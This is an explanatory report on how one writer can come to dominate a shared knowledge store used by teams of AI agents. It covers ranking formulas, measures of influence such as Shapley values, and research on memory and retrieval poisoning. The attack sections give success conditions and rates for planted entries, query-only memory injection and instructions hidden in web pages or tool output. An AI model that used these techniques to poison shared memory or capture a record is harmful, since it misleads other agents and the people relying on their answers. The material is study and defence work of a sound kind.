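# Who controls a shared knowledge store when AI agents write it together

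## What is a shared knowledge store, and how can one writer come to dominate it?

A shared knowledge store is a lasting record that several AI agents can read and at least some of them can write to. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, define an agent as a large language model that repeatedly plans a step, acts through software tools and observes the result. An agent normally loses what it has found out when its run ends, so agents that work for days, or in teams, need somewhere to keep their results. In early teams of agents, each agent had a private memory and exchanged messages with the others. According to *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), this led to repeated work and a lot of communication, and later designs gave the whole team one store.

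A shared store can greatly improve agents' results. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a store called ScaleMAS, where agents publish short messages that the others can search. Going from one agent to sixteen raised a small model's score on a web-research test from 38.1% to 65.3%, and agents working side by side without the store did worse at every group size. Agents save work by reusing each other's results, but this reliance also gives a writer power over its readers.

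### Kinds of store

A vector database holds documents or passages that software searches by similarity of meaning. An agent memory holds facts and lessons from earlier sessions. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Agent memory* gives the example of Mem0, a product with separate layers for a conversation, a session, a user and an organisation. Several agents can share the organisation layer.

Some teams use ordinary files or a wiki. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy proposed a pattern in which a language model maintains a set of linked pages. The Agentic AI Foundation describes two files that go with these pages, an index and a running log of activity. GitHub Next's *WikiKB* works similarly and keeps a history of every change in Git, the version-control system that programmers use.

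In a library of accepted results, submissions must pass a check before they are added. One example is a library where theorem-proving agents save lemmas (small intermediate results) for later agents. A message board has posts, replies and usually votes. The best-known one for agents is Moltbook, which opened in January 2026.

Control works differently in each of these stores. Readers of a vector database or an agent memory see only the few entries that a search returns, so the ranking matters most. On a wiki, one agent can overwrite another's text. In a library, control depends almost entirely on the check, and on a message board it depends a lot on the votes.

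### Five agents and a file on blood pressure

Research agents commonly use a store to record hypotheses and evidence, which *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes as a ledger. Suppose five agents, A to E, share a file on whether a certain drug lowers blood pressure. Each agent reads trial reports, adds entries, and searches the file before deciding what to read next. Each search returns five entries. At the end of the week, each agent answers a doctor's questions from the file.

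Agent A runs on a stronger model than the other agents, and it writes faster and better. By the end of the week it has written 60 clear, well-organised entries, while each of the others has written 10. In most of its entries, A concludes that the drug works. Agent B has found a trial of 400 patients in which the drug did no better than a placebo, and has written one entry about it. No agent is trying to deceive anyone, and A may well be right about the drug.

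### The life of an entry

B's entry has to get through several steps before it can change an answer.

An entry starts as a write, which *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) represents as five items, w = (a, c, s, t, p): the writing agent, the content, the scope (which agents may see it), the time, and the provenance (the record of where the content came from). Agent A gains influence at this step by writing more. If agents that later read the store never see a and p, they cannot tell five entries by five agents from five entries by A. ScaleMAS hides authors on purpose, so that readers judge a message by its content and its links.

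Some stores make a new entry readable immediately, while others hold it as a candidate until someone approves its promotion into the record that all agents trust. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a test store in which a policy can promote a candidate, ask for more evidence, keep the candidate private or abstain. Other agents can retrieve a candidate only after it is promoted. Whoever can promote candidates therefore has some power over every writer.

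Next the software indexes the entry. In a vector database it converts the text into an embedding, a long list of numbers, using a model that gives texts of similar meaning lists that point in similar directions. When a query q comes in, the software embeds that too and compares it with each entry m by cosine similarity:

cos(q, m) = (q · m) / (‖q‖ ‖m‖)

The value is 1 when the two lists point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Retrieval then keeps the k entries with the highest values, the "top k". *ENGRAM* (2025), a memory system for conversational agents, is typical. It takes the top k from each of three stores (events, facts and instructions), merges them, removes duplicates and cuts the result to 25 entries.

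This calculation favors entries whose wording is close to that of the questions, whether or not they are true, and a skilled writer will often produce such wording without trying. *The Crowded Embedding Space* (2026) states that a search returning one result fails when at least one wrong document lies closer to the query than the right one. Similarly, a top-five search misses B's trial when at least five other entries lie closer. If all 100 entries in the file matched a query equally well and the software picked five at random, A would supply three of them on average, about 7% of searches would return only A's entries, and 5% would include B's trial. A reader that searched for "trials in which the drug failed" would presumably find B's trial, but one that asked whether the drug works might not.

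Many stores add a second signal to similarity. ScaleMAS ranks a message m by

score(q, m) = s + Rel(q, m) / max Rel

where Rel measures how well the words match, max Rel is the best match in the store, and s is a weight between 0 and 1 that rises with citations. Each message that cites m moves s a fraction α of the way towards 1, and all weights decay over time. Take α as 0.2 for illustration and ignore the decay. Four citations then bring s to 0.59, which is enough to lift a message with half the best match's relevance above the best match itself, if no other message has cited that one. Qi and colleagues find that citations are a good proxy for quality. But their published rules do not exclude self-citation, and in their own worked example the first agent's second message cites its first. A writer as busy as A would collect such weight as a by-product of ordinary work.

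Retrieval helps only if some agent searches. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) reports an experiment that removed one clause from the set-up and examined what agents still read. In one of two implementations, 29 of 100 agents had a partner that wrote an entry to the shared memory, and none of the 29 listed the memory's contents after that. Sixteen had already submitted their work, and the other thirteen kept running without listing the contents again. The only access to any of these entries was a single read by name.

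A reader that sees an entry tends to accept it. Li and colleagues had a separate agent answer questions from the store alone. When the store held a false entry and no competing true one, the agent repeated the falsehood in 97 to 99% of cases, in all four model families tested. When a true entry stood beside the false one, the agent gave only the false answer in 15% of 160 cases and named both answers in another 29%. The 97 to 99% figure is probably close to the worst case, because the agent had no other source to check. Still, the gap between the two results indicates how much B's entry could matter if it appeared on the same page of results as A's.

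The reader then acts on the entry, here by answering the doctor, which gives the entry an effect outside the store. Agents often write something back as well. They condense long records into summaries, and the Agentic AI Foundation points out that a mistaken conclusion can survive in a summary after its supporting material has gone. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) notes that an old summary can also rank above newer evidence because it matches queries more strongly. *Viva La Vida* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026) traced a related accident in a system that searched for proofs in coding theory. The system extracted lemmas from attempted proofs and also from the reviews that rejected those attempts. Of 93 lemmas, 24 came from reviews and carried no sign that the reviewer had been refuting something. Of the 1,469 answers that proving agents later got from the library, 174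 cited at least one of those 24 lemmas. This shows that the agents were exposed to them, but Xu and colleagues did not measure whether the proofs got worse as a result.

The last step is the write-back, in which readers write their own entries based on what they have read. Li and colleagues switched off the agents' access to the shared memory but let them keep proposing entries. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 went from 8.3 proposed entries per run to 2.2, so about three quarters of their proposals had depended on reading the memory. The number of false entries hardly changed (28 with access, 27 without), which means the write-back mostly added agreement with errors that were already there. That agreement helps A, because when C and D restate A's conclusion in their own entries, the file seems to hold three opinions instead of one.

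### Influence, predominance and capture

A writer's influence is how much readers' answers or actions would change if that writer's entries were absent. We can measure A's influence by deleting its 60 entries, asking the doctor's questions again and comparing the answers. If the other four writers had covered the same trials, the answers might barely change. B's single entry could have more influence than all 60 of A's if it changed an answer from "yes" to "the evidence is mixed".

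So we can't infer much about an agent's influence from its share of the writing. On Moltbook, the most active 1% of agents wrote 31.7% of the posts that *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) classes as discursive, and nearly 40% of the agents posted exactly once. Attention was even more concentrated than posting. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one party has everything. The coefficient was 0.601 for posts and 0.992 for upvotes, and many agents wrote a good deal but got almost no response.

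A shared knowledge store is captured when one writer, or one group acting together, decides what stays in it and others cannot correct it. The term comes from political economy, where "state capture" means a minority taking control of government for its own ends. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023) applies it to the Croatian-language Wikipedia. From at least 2011 until 2020, a small group of administrators controlled that edition, which had on average about 180 active editors a month. They introduced far-right bias and disinformation, and they reverted, banned and blocked editors who objected. Between 2017 and 2020, the article on Jasenovac, a Second World War concentration and extermination camp, described it as a "collection and labor camp".

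The treatment of the objectors made this capture. A writer who supplies most of a record may only be the best informed, and a team that limited its best writer to an equal share would know less. A predominates in the blood-pressure file, which is fine as long as a sound objection from B can get into the file, stay there and reach readers. The line between predominance and capture is not sharp, though. If B's entry is in the file but no search ever returns it, B has the same formal rights as A but no effect. No agent chose that outcome, but if B cannot change it, the doctor is no better off than if A had deleted the entry.

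### Three routes to dominance

The simplest way for one writer to dominate a shared store is to write so many entries that they fill the search results. This can happen by accident. *MemX* (2026), which describes a memory system for AI assistants, reports that in a store of about a thousand records, the top five results for some queries were all near-copies on one topic when no filter was used.

A persuasive writer can dominate a store with fewer entries, because readers adopt them more readily. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) mixed large, medium and small models in groups of 24 and gave each model its own meaningless five-letter label. Agents drawn at random then passed labels to one another in pairs, without a shared record, until the group agreed on one. In all seven model families, the group most often settled on the strongest model's label. Every agent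 was equally likely to speak and no label was correct, so neither volume nor better information explains the result. The paper attributes it to stronger models sticking more consistently to whichever label is most common in their memory, which may not be persuasion in the usual sense but has the same effect on the group.

Timing is the third route. Margalit and colleagues found a case in MemClaw, a commercial memory service, where one filter rejects near-duplicates immediately and a separate process looks for contradictions afterwards. A correction usually resembles the entry it corrects. If A writes that the drug lowered pressure by 8 points in a certain trial and B later writes the same sentence with a 2, the filter can reject B's version before the contradiction check runs. An early lead can also grow by itself. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*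 (2026), groups of agents chose among 48 songs. Popularity was more concentrated when agents could see what others had picked, with an average Gini coefficient of 0.706 or 0.794, depending on the strength of the social signal, compared with 0.446 when they chose alone. On a wiki, the advantage may instead go to whoever saves the page last.

### Who the dominant writer might be

Writers with quite different intentions can use any of the three routes. A hostile outsider is not part of the team but can still get text into the store, for instance by planting a false trial report where the agents will collect it. Torra and Bras-Amorós (2026), in *Memory poisoning and secure multi-agent systems*, define memory poisoning as the deliberate modification of an agent's memory by a malicious agent that intends harm. Most security research focuses on this case.

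A compromised agent is still a member of the team. Agent C might read a web page with hidden instructions and save a fabricated result to the store. The result could sit unused for days until an agent retrieves it to answer a question. To the other four agents, it looks like any other entry under C's name, backed by C's track record.

An honest member can also dominate the store by writing too much. Suppose A finds the same trial in a conference abstract and a journal article, mistakes it for two trials, and writes six entries based on that error. A strict rule about who may access the store wouldn't help, because A is supposed to have access. Excluding A would remove the error along with most of what the team knows about the drug.

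## How is a writer's influence over the record measured?

To decide whether agent A dominates the blood-pressure file, the people who run it need to measure A's influence. The easiest way is to count A's entries. Other measures track how much of A's text survives later edits, how often searches return it, how often readers cite it or act on it, and how much readers' answers change when it is removed. Only the last measure fits the earlier definition of influence, but it requires the most resources, so researchers often use the others as substitutes.

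### Counting entries

Counting each writer's entries requires only an author's name on each entry, but the result depends heavily on what one counts and for how long. Price and colleagues found a Gini coefficient of 0.601 for posts on Moltbook over the first twelve days, while *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* reports 0.746 over sixty days. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026) reports 0.84 for posts and comments combined over two weeks, compared with 0.47 on Reddit.

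A count of entries also doesn't show whether anyone read them, even for Moltbook's most prolific agent, which wrote 10,235 posts in the sixty days, about one every eight minutes.

### Text that survives later edits

On a wiki, where writers change each other's text, one can measure a writer's influence by counting how many of their words remain. Adler and de Alfaro used the survival of text to compute reputations for Wikipedia's editors. Priedhorsky, Chen and colleagues (2007) extended this idea in *Creating, Destroying, and Restoring Value in Wikipedia* by weighting each surviving word by the number of times readers saw it.

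Priedhorsky and colleagues measure an editor's influence in persistent word views. An editor is credited with one each time a reader loads a page containing a word that the editor added. If an article goes through five versions with 100 views each, the editor who added a word that lasts for the first four is credited with 400. To track words, the software compares the word lists of successive versions, ignoring punctuation, capitalization and very common words. An editor who undoes vandalism gets no credit for the restored words, and later views of them are credited to their original authors. Wikipedia had no view logs for most of the period, so the researchers estimated past views from a month of server logs in 2007, scaled to Wikipedia's earlier traffic and size.

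The study covered 58 million edits by 4.2 million editors, up to October 2006. The 10% of editors with the most edits supplied 86% of persistent word views, and the top 0.1%, about 4,200 accounts, supplied 44%. Within that group of frequent editors, however, the number of edits was a poor guide to influence. Bots held nine of the top ten places by number of edits but none of the top ten by persistent word views.

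Page views and edits had essentially no correlation. A single change can have a large effect on a page that many people read and few people edit. The article "Message", for example, was edited only about once every 19 days, but it was the top Google result for that word. When someone deleted its whole text in January 2006, the page stayed blank for 35 hours and about 120,000 views.

The method misattributes some text. If an editor moves a paragraph to another article, that editor gets the credit for it. A more serious problem is that text can survive because it is good or because nobody can remove it. The administrators who captured the Croatian Wikipedia would presumably have scored well, since they blocked the editors who objected. In a store where agents add entries but never delete them, everything survives, so the measure becomes a word count, weighted by views if the store records them.

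### Ownership within each file

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) uses a measure called code sharing, which shows how far agents work on the same text. For one agent and one file, it is the proportion of the file that other agents wrote. The agent's overall score is an average across files, weighted by the agent's own share of each file. If s is the agent's share of a file, then

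code sharing = Σ s(1 − s) / Σ s

where the sums run over files. An agent that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another scores 0.18. A score of zero means that the agent never touched a file that others had worked on.

Anthropic used the measure in an experiment that gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all of them shared a forum and a code repository. Anthropic tested five Claude models with different prompts. Some prompts let the agents form their own teams, some specified which kinds of team to form, and some put one agent in charge as CEO. The prompts made little difference, and all the games were bad.

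The models differed a lot in how they coordinated. To change the main version of the game, an agent had to open a pull request, a proposed change that takes effect only once it is merged. In groups of 80, agents running on Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and those on Opus 4.6 opened 980, but both closed few of them. The agents made conflicting changes to the same files and abandoned the conflicting changes. For these two models, the fraction of pull requests merged fell steeply as the groups grew.

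Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their pull requests, but they avoided conflict by hardly touching each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with relatively high code sharing.

A high merge rate doesn't show that agents are checking or improving each other's work. How evenly control seems to be spread also depends on whether one measures it across the whole repository or within each file. If 80 agents each own an equal number of files, control of the repository looks evenly spread, yet every file has a single dominant writer. The same could happen in a knowledge store where each agent covers its own topic. A doctor who asks about one drug would then depend on one writer, even if every agent contributed equally overall.

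### Share of retrievals

In a store that agents search, a log can record whose entries each search returned. This is a closer measure of influence than a count of entries, because an entry that no search returns can't affect an answer.

The Herfindahl index, which economists use to measure how concentrated a market is, turns such shares into one number. It is the sum of the squared shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

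The index, H, is 1 when one writer supplies everything and 1/n when n writers supply equal amounts. Its inverse, 1/H, is the number of equal writers that would give the same concentration. For the blood-pressure file, where A wrote 60 entries and four others wrote 10 each, H is 0.40, the same as for 2.5 equal writers.

Suppose a different store has just three writers and 100 entries, and its searches have returned 200 results.

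| Writer | Entries | Share | Share squared | Retrievals | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 50 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| B | 30 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 30 | 0.15 | 0.0225 |
| C | 10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 120 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Total | 100 | 1 | **0.46** | 200 | 1 | **0.445** |

The two indices are almost equal, at 0.46 and 0.445, but the dominant writer has changed from A to C. Searches returned each of C's entries 12 times on average, and each of A's less than once. The index doesn't identify the dominant writer, so it should always appear with each writer's share.

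The index also depends on knowing who the writers are. If C spread its 120 retrievals equally over four accounts, H would fall to 0.175, equivalent to nearly six equal writers, even though readers would see the same text. Even honest agents may not be fully independent of one another. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents running on the same model chose the same name for a code branch, "mvp-game-loop".

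### Citations and actions

An agent that receives five entries may use only one. Asking it to cite its sources is one way to find out which. *Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a system that gives each game-playing agent up to eight stored lessons before it acts, tagged so that researchers can count citations. Each agent in that system has its own memory, but the same tags would work in a shared one.

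Citations are not a reliable record of use. *Quantifying Document Impact in RAG-LLMs* (2026) notes that models don't always follow instructions to cite and may overlook a source in the middle of a long prompt. Checking the citations afterwards doesn't solve this. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) points out that such checks test whether a source could support a claim, not whether it caused the model to make the claim.

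Zhang (2026), in *The Troy Moment*, distinguishes between seeing another agent's post, citing it, verifying it independently, and acting on it. Teams of three agents shared a code repository and a message board, and each event had an identifier so that Zhang could trace what happened after a post. Each team had to repair a real bug, but one of the tests contradicted the correct behavior, and the agents were not allowed to change that test. Reading and posting were optional and used none of an agent's turns.

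Usually, one agent posted a diagnosis, and the others inspected the code themselves before endorsing it or changing course. In one case, an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol identified the contradiction. An agent running on Claude Fable 5.1 then confirmed it, told the others not to edit the test and reported the problem to a human. An agent running on Gemini 3.8 Flash checked the code again before closing the task. The first post clearly directed the others' attention, but they took their evidence from the code. If they would have found the contradiction anyway, that post had little influence on the outcome, despite all the responses to it.

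Zhang's results also show how much citation rates depend on the instructions. In teams of three Sol agents with the same tools, between 88 and 92% of each agent's posts cited an earlier event under one prompt, and between 22 and 27% did under another. The teams recognized the contradiction in four of seven tasks under both prompts, but seven tasks are too few to rule out a difference.

These agents could check a claim by opening a file. Zhang planted no false posts, so the experiment doesn't show how much influence a misleading post would have had. Li and colleagues' results on false entries suggest that readers with no other source to check are much more likely to be misled.

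### Removing a writer's entries

The most direct measure is the deletion test that defines influence. Let Q be a set of questions. The influence of writer w is then

I(w) = (1/|Q|) Σ d(answer with the full store, answer without w's entries)

where the sum runs over the questions, and d is 1 if the two answers differ and 0 if they agree. One can also use the change in the probability that the model gives to its original answer.

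To measure A's influence, a tester has to delete A's entries from the store and run the search again. Other entries, perhaps including B's trial, then move up into the top five. Blanking out A's entries in results already returned would only leave the reader with fewer entries, and would miss the part of A's influence that comes from keeping other writers out of the results.

The test must also allow for chance, because a model can answer the same question differently on a second try. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *One Fact, Many Places* that GPT-6.1 Sol, given identical inputs, switched between right and wrong on 3% of one set of questions. A tester should therefore run the full store twice to see how often answers change by chance, and count only the changes beyond that rate.

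*Jevidence* (2026) states that removing m items one at a time takes m + 1 runs per question. For the blood-pressure file, that would mean 101 runs to test its 100 entries, but only six to test its five writers.

Deletion still misses some of A's influence, because any restatements of A's conclusion by C and D stay in the file. Measuring this part too would require repeating the whole week without A several times, because the other agents would probably act differently each time.

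### When two writers say the same thing

Measuring a writer's influence by removing one writer at a time can give a badly wrong answer when entries overlap. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (Ye and Yoganarasimhan, 2025) gives an example with two documents that have the same useful content and a third that contributes nothing. Removing either of the first two changes almost nothing, because the other still supplies the same content, so both get a value of about zero. Someone who concluded that both were useless and removed them would lose all the value.

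Yuan and colleagues measured how often this happens with long documents that repeat a fact, for instance in a chart and again in the text. They took questions that a model had answered correctly and covered one location of the fact, then every location they had identified. Across four models, 76 to 94% of the answers stayed correct with one location covered, and 20 to 53% with all the identified locations covered. For 41 to 56% of the answers, covering one location didn't reveal that the model depended on the fact. They chose only questions whose fact appeared more than once, so the figures don't apply to questions in general. Even covering every identified location can't show which copy the model read.

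If testers delete only one writer's entries at a time, two writers who agree can each appear to have no influence even though together they determine the answer. A group acting together could hide this way, so testers should also delete several writers' entries at once.

The opposite error, double counting, occurs when a reader needs two entries together. Suppose one entry gives a trial's result and another shows that the patients received the wrong dose. If removing either one changes the answer, each gets full credit, and the credits add up to twice the effect.

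The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, deals with both problems. Imagine adding the writers to an empty store one at a time, in random order. Let U(S) be the value of the answers that readers give when the store contains only the entries of the writers in S, with U set to 0 for the empty store. Writer i's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders:

φᵢ = average of [U(P ∪ {i}) − U(P)]

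where P is the set of writers who came before i. If A and D report the same decisive trial and C adds nothing, there are six possible orders. A comes before D in three of them and gets the whole credit of 1, and D gets it in the other three. A and D therefore receive ½ each, and C receives 0. The two writers whose entries only work together also get ½ each.

Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025), in *MaxShapley*, list the four conditions that only the Shapley value satisfies:

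- The credits add up to the total value.
- Writers who contribute equally to every group get equal credit.
- A writer who never changes the value gets nothing.
- Credits for separate questions can be added together.

Patel and colleagues, like Ye and Yoganarasimhan, define U as the quality of the answer, so a writer who misleads readers could get a negative score. To measure influence whether it is good or bad, one could instead define U as how closely the answers match those from the full store.

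The main drawback is cost, because an exact calculation has to try every combination of sources. Ye and Yoganarasimhan paid about $1.30 per query to run it on summaries of eight Amazon reviews, which have 255 combinations. Five writers have only 31, so a small team could afford the calculation for a sample of questions, but it would be infeasible for 100 separate entries.

In the same experiment, giving each returned review equal credit, as a count of retrievals does, needs less computation but missed the Shapley value by more than 150% on average. Weighting reviews by their similarity to the query reduced the error to about 32%. The 150% figure probably overstates the practical problem, because percentage errors become very large for reviews with values near zero. In one example, the eight reviews had values from 0.17 to 1.83, and an equal split would have given each about 1.13.

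Faster methods involve compromises. Ye and Yoganarasimhan group similar documents and calculate a value for each group, which gave an error of about 26% with 2% of the full computation. Patel and colleagues have a model divide the answer into key points and score how well each source supports each point. If two sources score 0.6 and 1.0 on a point, the method splits the first 0.6 equally and gives the remaining 0.4 to the stronger source, for totals of 0.3 and 0.7. This uses less than 6% of the tokens of the full calculation. However, it doesn't test what the answering model would have written without a source, so, like a citation check, it measures whether a source supports the answer, not whether it caused it.

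Shapley values also reward copying. Suppose A and one other writer have each reported the decisive trial, so each has a value of ½. If A posts the same report under eight more names, each of the ten accounts has a value of 1/10, which gives A a total of 9/10 and leaves the other writer with 1/10. Treating A's nine accounts as one writer restores the equal split, but this requires knowing that A runs them all.

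## How few entries does it take to change what readers are told?

A writer can fill a search that returns five results with five entries, however large the store is. In a store of 10,000 entries those five are 0.05% of the total, but a reader whose question they match sees nothing else. If n of a writer's entries match a question better than anything else in the store, the writer supplies this share of the top k results:

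share = min(n, k) / k

The formula doesn't include the size of the store, so adding 9,000 entries about other drugs to the blood-pressure file would not dilute A's five entries about this one.

Most of the evidence comes from security research, in which someone plants false entries on purpose, but an honest mistake can reach readers the same way.

### Two conditions for changing an answer

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, set out what a planted entry has to achieve. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the usual name for having a model answer from retrieved passages.) Let q be a question, D the store, P the planted entry and R the false answer that the attacker wants. Then:

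- Retrieval: P ∈ top-k(q, D ∪ {P})
- Answer: answer(q, {P}) = R

In words, the search must return P among its k results, and a model that reads P must answer R. The answer condition considers P on its own because Zou and colleagues expect a text that misleads a model by itself to be more likely to mislead it in company. If the model would never give R without P, the chance of success is a product:

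Pr(R) = Pr(search returns P) × Pr(model answers R, given P)

Zou and colleagues also tested texts that met only one condition, using Natural Questions, a set of real search queries with passages from Wikipedia. Texts that matched the question but contained no answer filled all of the search results, but the model gave the false answer only 3% of the time. Convincing false passages that were not adjusted for the search filled about half of the results, and the model gave the false answer to 69% of questions. Texts written both to match the question and to convince the model filled 96% of the results, and the model gave the false answer to 97% of questions.

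On HotpotQA, where each question needs facts from two Wikipedia articles, the unadjusted false passages took 99% of the places and succeeded every time. So a false passage may not need adjusting if it is clearly about the subject of the question.

### From five entries to one

The 97% result used five planted texts for each of 100 questions, in a store of 2,681,468 genuine passages, with a search that returned five results. Zou and colleagues repeated the test with the same questions on a store about eight times larger, containing 21 million Wikipedia passages, and the success rate fell by only two points, to 95%. Returning more than five results reduced the success rate further, because the results then included genuine passages.

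Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, objects that a test in which all five results are planted texts shows only whether a model follows a context the attacker wrote, not how it weighs conflicting evidence. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) had already limited the attacker to one text per question. According to Korn, the two versions of its attack succeeded on 95% and 97% of questions in the Natural Questions dataset.

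Korn ran a harder test of this kind on GPT-5-mini, with one planted passage and ten results. He kept 921 questions for which the ten results included at least one passage with the right answer. Some runs used a passage written both to be retrieved and to persuade, and others used a plainly written wrong passage, much like an outdated or mistaken entry.

The plain passage reached the top ten for about 61.5% of questions. When it did, an ordinary system gave the false answer to 49.3% of the questions it otherwise got right. Multiplying the two rates gives about 30%, close to the 30.7% Korn observed. The search returned the crafted passage almost every time, and the system then gave the false answer in 81.9% of cases. Better retrieval accounts for part of the increase and persuasive wording for the rest.

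The figure for the plain passage seems to me more worrying for a team that nobody is attacking. One ordinary mistake among ten passages changed about half the answers when the model saw it. But the other nine passages didn't all address the question, so only one or two may have contradicted the false claim. GPT-5-mini is also a small model, well behind current ones.

### Other ways of reading the same store

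Korn compared four systems that use the same model in different ways. The table shows how often each system gave the false answer, counting only questions that it answered correctly when nothing was planted. The figures for the plain passage also exclude questions where the system never received that passage.

| System | Crafted passage | Plain wrong passage |
|---|---|---|
| One search, then an answer | 81.9% | 49.3% |
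| One reader per passage, then a debate | 45.5% | 44.7% |
| An agent that can search again | 43.8% | 14.9% |
| Recursive reading of about 2,600 passages | 24.4% | 16.1% |

An agent that can search again may find other sources that contradict a false passage, which probably explains its low rate for plain errors. The recursive system writes code to filter and compare passages from every article an initial search returns. It was the most resistant to the crafted passage, but Korn can't say how much of that resistance comes from the method and how much from diluting one false passage among 2,600.

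The debating system did worse than its row suggests. Even with nothing planted, it answered only 56.6% of questions correctly and gave no definite answer to 41.4%. Korn notes that this may be partly because his version differs from the original.

A reader usually gets no warning of the conflict. The ordinary system gave the right answer and pointed out the contradiction in at most 7.5% of its responses to the crafted passage.

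### Knowledge graphs

A knowledge graph stores facts as nodes and links, such as a drug, a trial and the relation between them. Some systems use a model to extract these entities and relations from text, then group them into communities that the software can summarize and search. *KEPo* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary poisoning works poorly on these systems, with success rates falling by as much as 80% compared with plain text retrieval. A planted text tends to produce a small cluster with few links to the rest of the graph, so it ranks low. The paper also presents an attack that ties the false claim to facts already in the graph, and this attack outperformed the older ones. The graph makes poisoning harder, but an attacker doesn't necessarily need many entries.

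An attacker who can write to the graph directly can skip the extraction step. *Oracle Poisoning* (Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a graph of a software codebase that has about 42 million nodes and is used by agents in production. Five scenarios added 19 nodes in total, and a sixth only changed the properties of one existing node. In one scenario, an agent first reported that it could not confirm whether the code checked user input for a certain kind of attack. After researchers added three false nodes describing such a check, the agent concluded that the risk appeared to be mitigated.

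Nine models from three companies accepted the false records in all 269 valid trials when the question was directly about those records. With open-ended prompts, the rate fell to between 3% and 55%, depending on the model. A direct query to a graph returns the records that match it, so a false record about a specific item may have no competing records.

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues also found that GPT-5.1 never trusted the false records when they were pasted into its prompt, but always did when it fetched them with a tool. Tests that paste entries into a prompt may therefore understate the danger for some models.

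Making the graph read-only for agents removed the direct route. Giving agents other tools to check the graph reduced acceptance from 100% to between 0 and 25%. Adding warnings to the system prompt had no effect. For shared knowledge stores, cross-checking is more useful than read-only access because agents are supposed to write to the store.

### Agent memories

*AgentPoison* (2024) describes an attack on the memories and knowledge bases of agents, tested on three agents. The planted entries come up when a query contains a trigger the attacker chose, so the attacker only needs to get the trigger into the query, not predict the whole question. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, report that the attack succeeded over 80% of the time with less than 0.1% of the store poisoned.

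AgentPoison requires the attacker to have write access to the store. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) presents MINJA, an attack that doesn't require this access. The attacker sends queries as an ordinary user, and the agent itself saves the harmful records, which later affect other users. Lin and colleagues describe another attack in which the attacker controls only a web page that the agent happens to read.

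These results don't show how long one planted item keeps affecting an agent. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tracked a single planted instruction through five memory systems while an agent running on GPT-5.6-Luna carried out a series of tasks. The instruction appeared once, in the output of a tool, and could affect later tasks only through memory. A-MEM, a system of linked notes, retrieved the instruction in 89.8% of later tasks, and the agent followed it in 23.4% of those, or 21.0% of all later tasks. With the other four systems, the agent followed it in 8 to 20% of all later tasks. When another model repeatedly revised the instruction to suit each memory system, the range across all five rose to between 9 and 46%.

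The agent also wrote new versions of a single planted instruction into memory. In the runs with the original wording, 18 to 40% of the sessions that retrieved the instruction received one of these later versions, often alongside the planted one. The write-back step produced these versions, and in a shared store they could reach other agents.

Earlier harmless memories greatly reduced the share of tasks affected. When the researchers gave the agent about 50 sessions of ordinary conversation before a mixed series of tasks, between 0 and 5.3% of the later tasks were affected. For A-MEM and another system, Memora, almost all of the reduction came from retrieving the instruction less often. The share of tasks that retrieved it fell by more than 30 percentage points compared with the same tasks without the conversations, while the agent's chance of following it once retrieved stayed just above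 10%. Even with a low rate per task, 45% of runs in Memora had at least one affected task.

This seems to conflict with the finding that an attack works nearly as well in a store of 21 million passages. That attack probably worked because Zou and colleagues aimed each text at one known question, which few of the 21 million passages addressed. An instruction meant to affect many different tasks has to compete with the memories that best match each task.

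### What the high success rates assume

An attacker who knows the question in advance has a large advantage, and much of the research assumes this knowledge. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers 135 works, 64 of them mainly about attacks. In 33 of those 64, the attacker aims at a fixed target known beforehand, such as a particular question or record.

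Some tests also use very small stores. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of 61 to 91% with one planted document per question. But its store for Natural Questions held only 115 to 127 of the 2.68 million genuine passages, plus 100 planted documents, so nearly half of the store was false. Each planted document therefore competed with far fewer genuine passages than it would in a full store.

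In these tests, the attacker can usually add text freely, and the questions tend to have one short, checkable answer. "Who directed this film?" is easier to score than "Does this drug work?", where a planted entry might change an answer's emphasis without replacing the answer.

These assumptions are hard for an outsider to meet, but an agent inside the team often meets them without trying. Agent A can write anything to the blood-pressure file, and it knows roughly what the doctor will ask. The high success rates may therefore better indicate what a compromised or mistaken agent on the team can do than what an outsider can.

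### Rerankers and filters

*The Price of Safety* (2026) explains that a defense can check an entry at three points: when an agent writes it, when a search returns it, or just before an agent acts on it. Many search systems already include a reranker, which helps at the second point. A reranker is a second model that reads the question together with each candidate passage and reorders the results.

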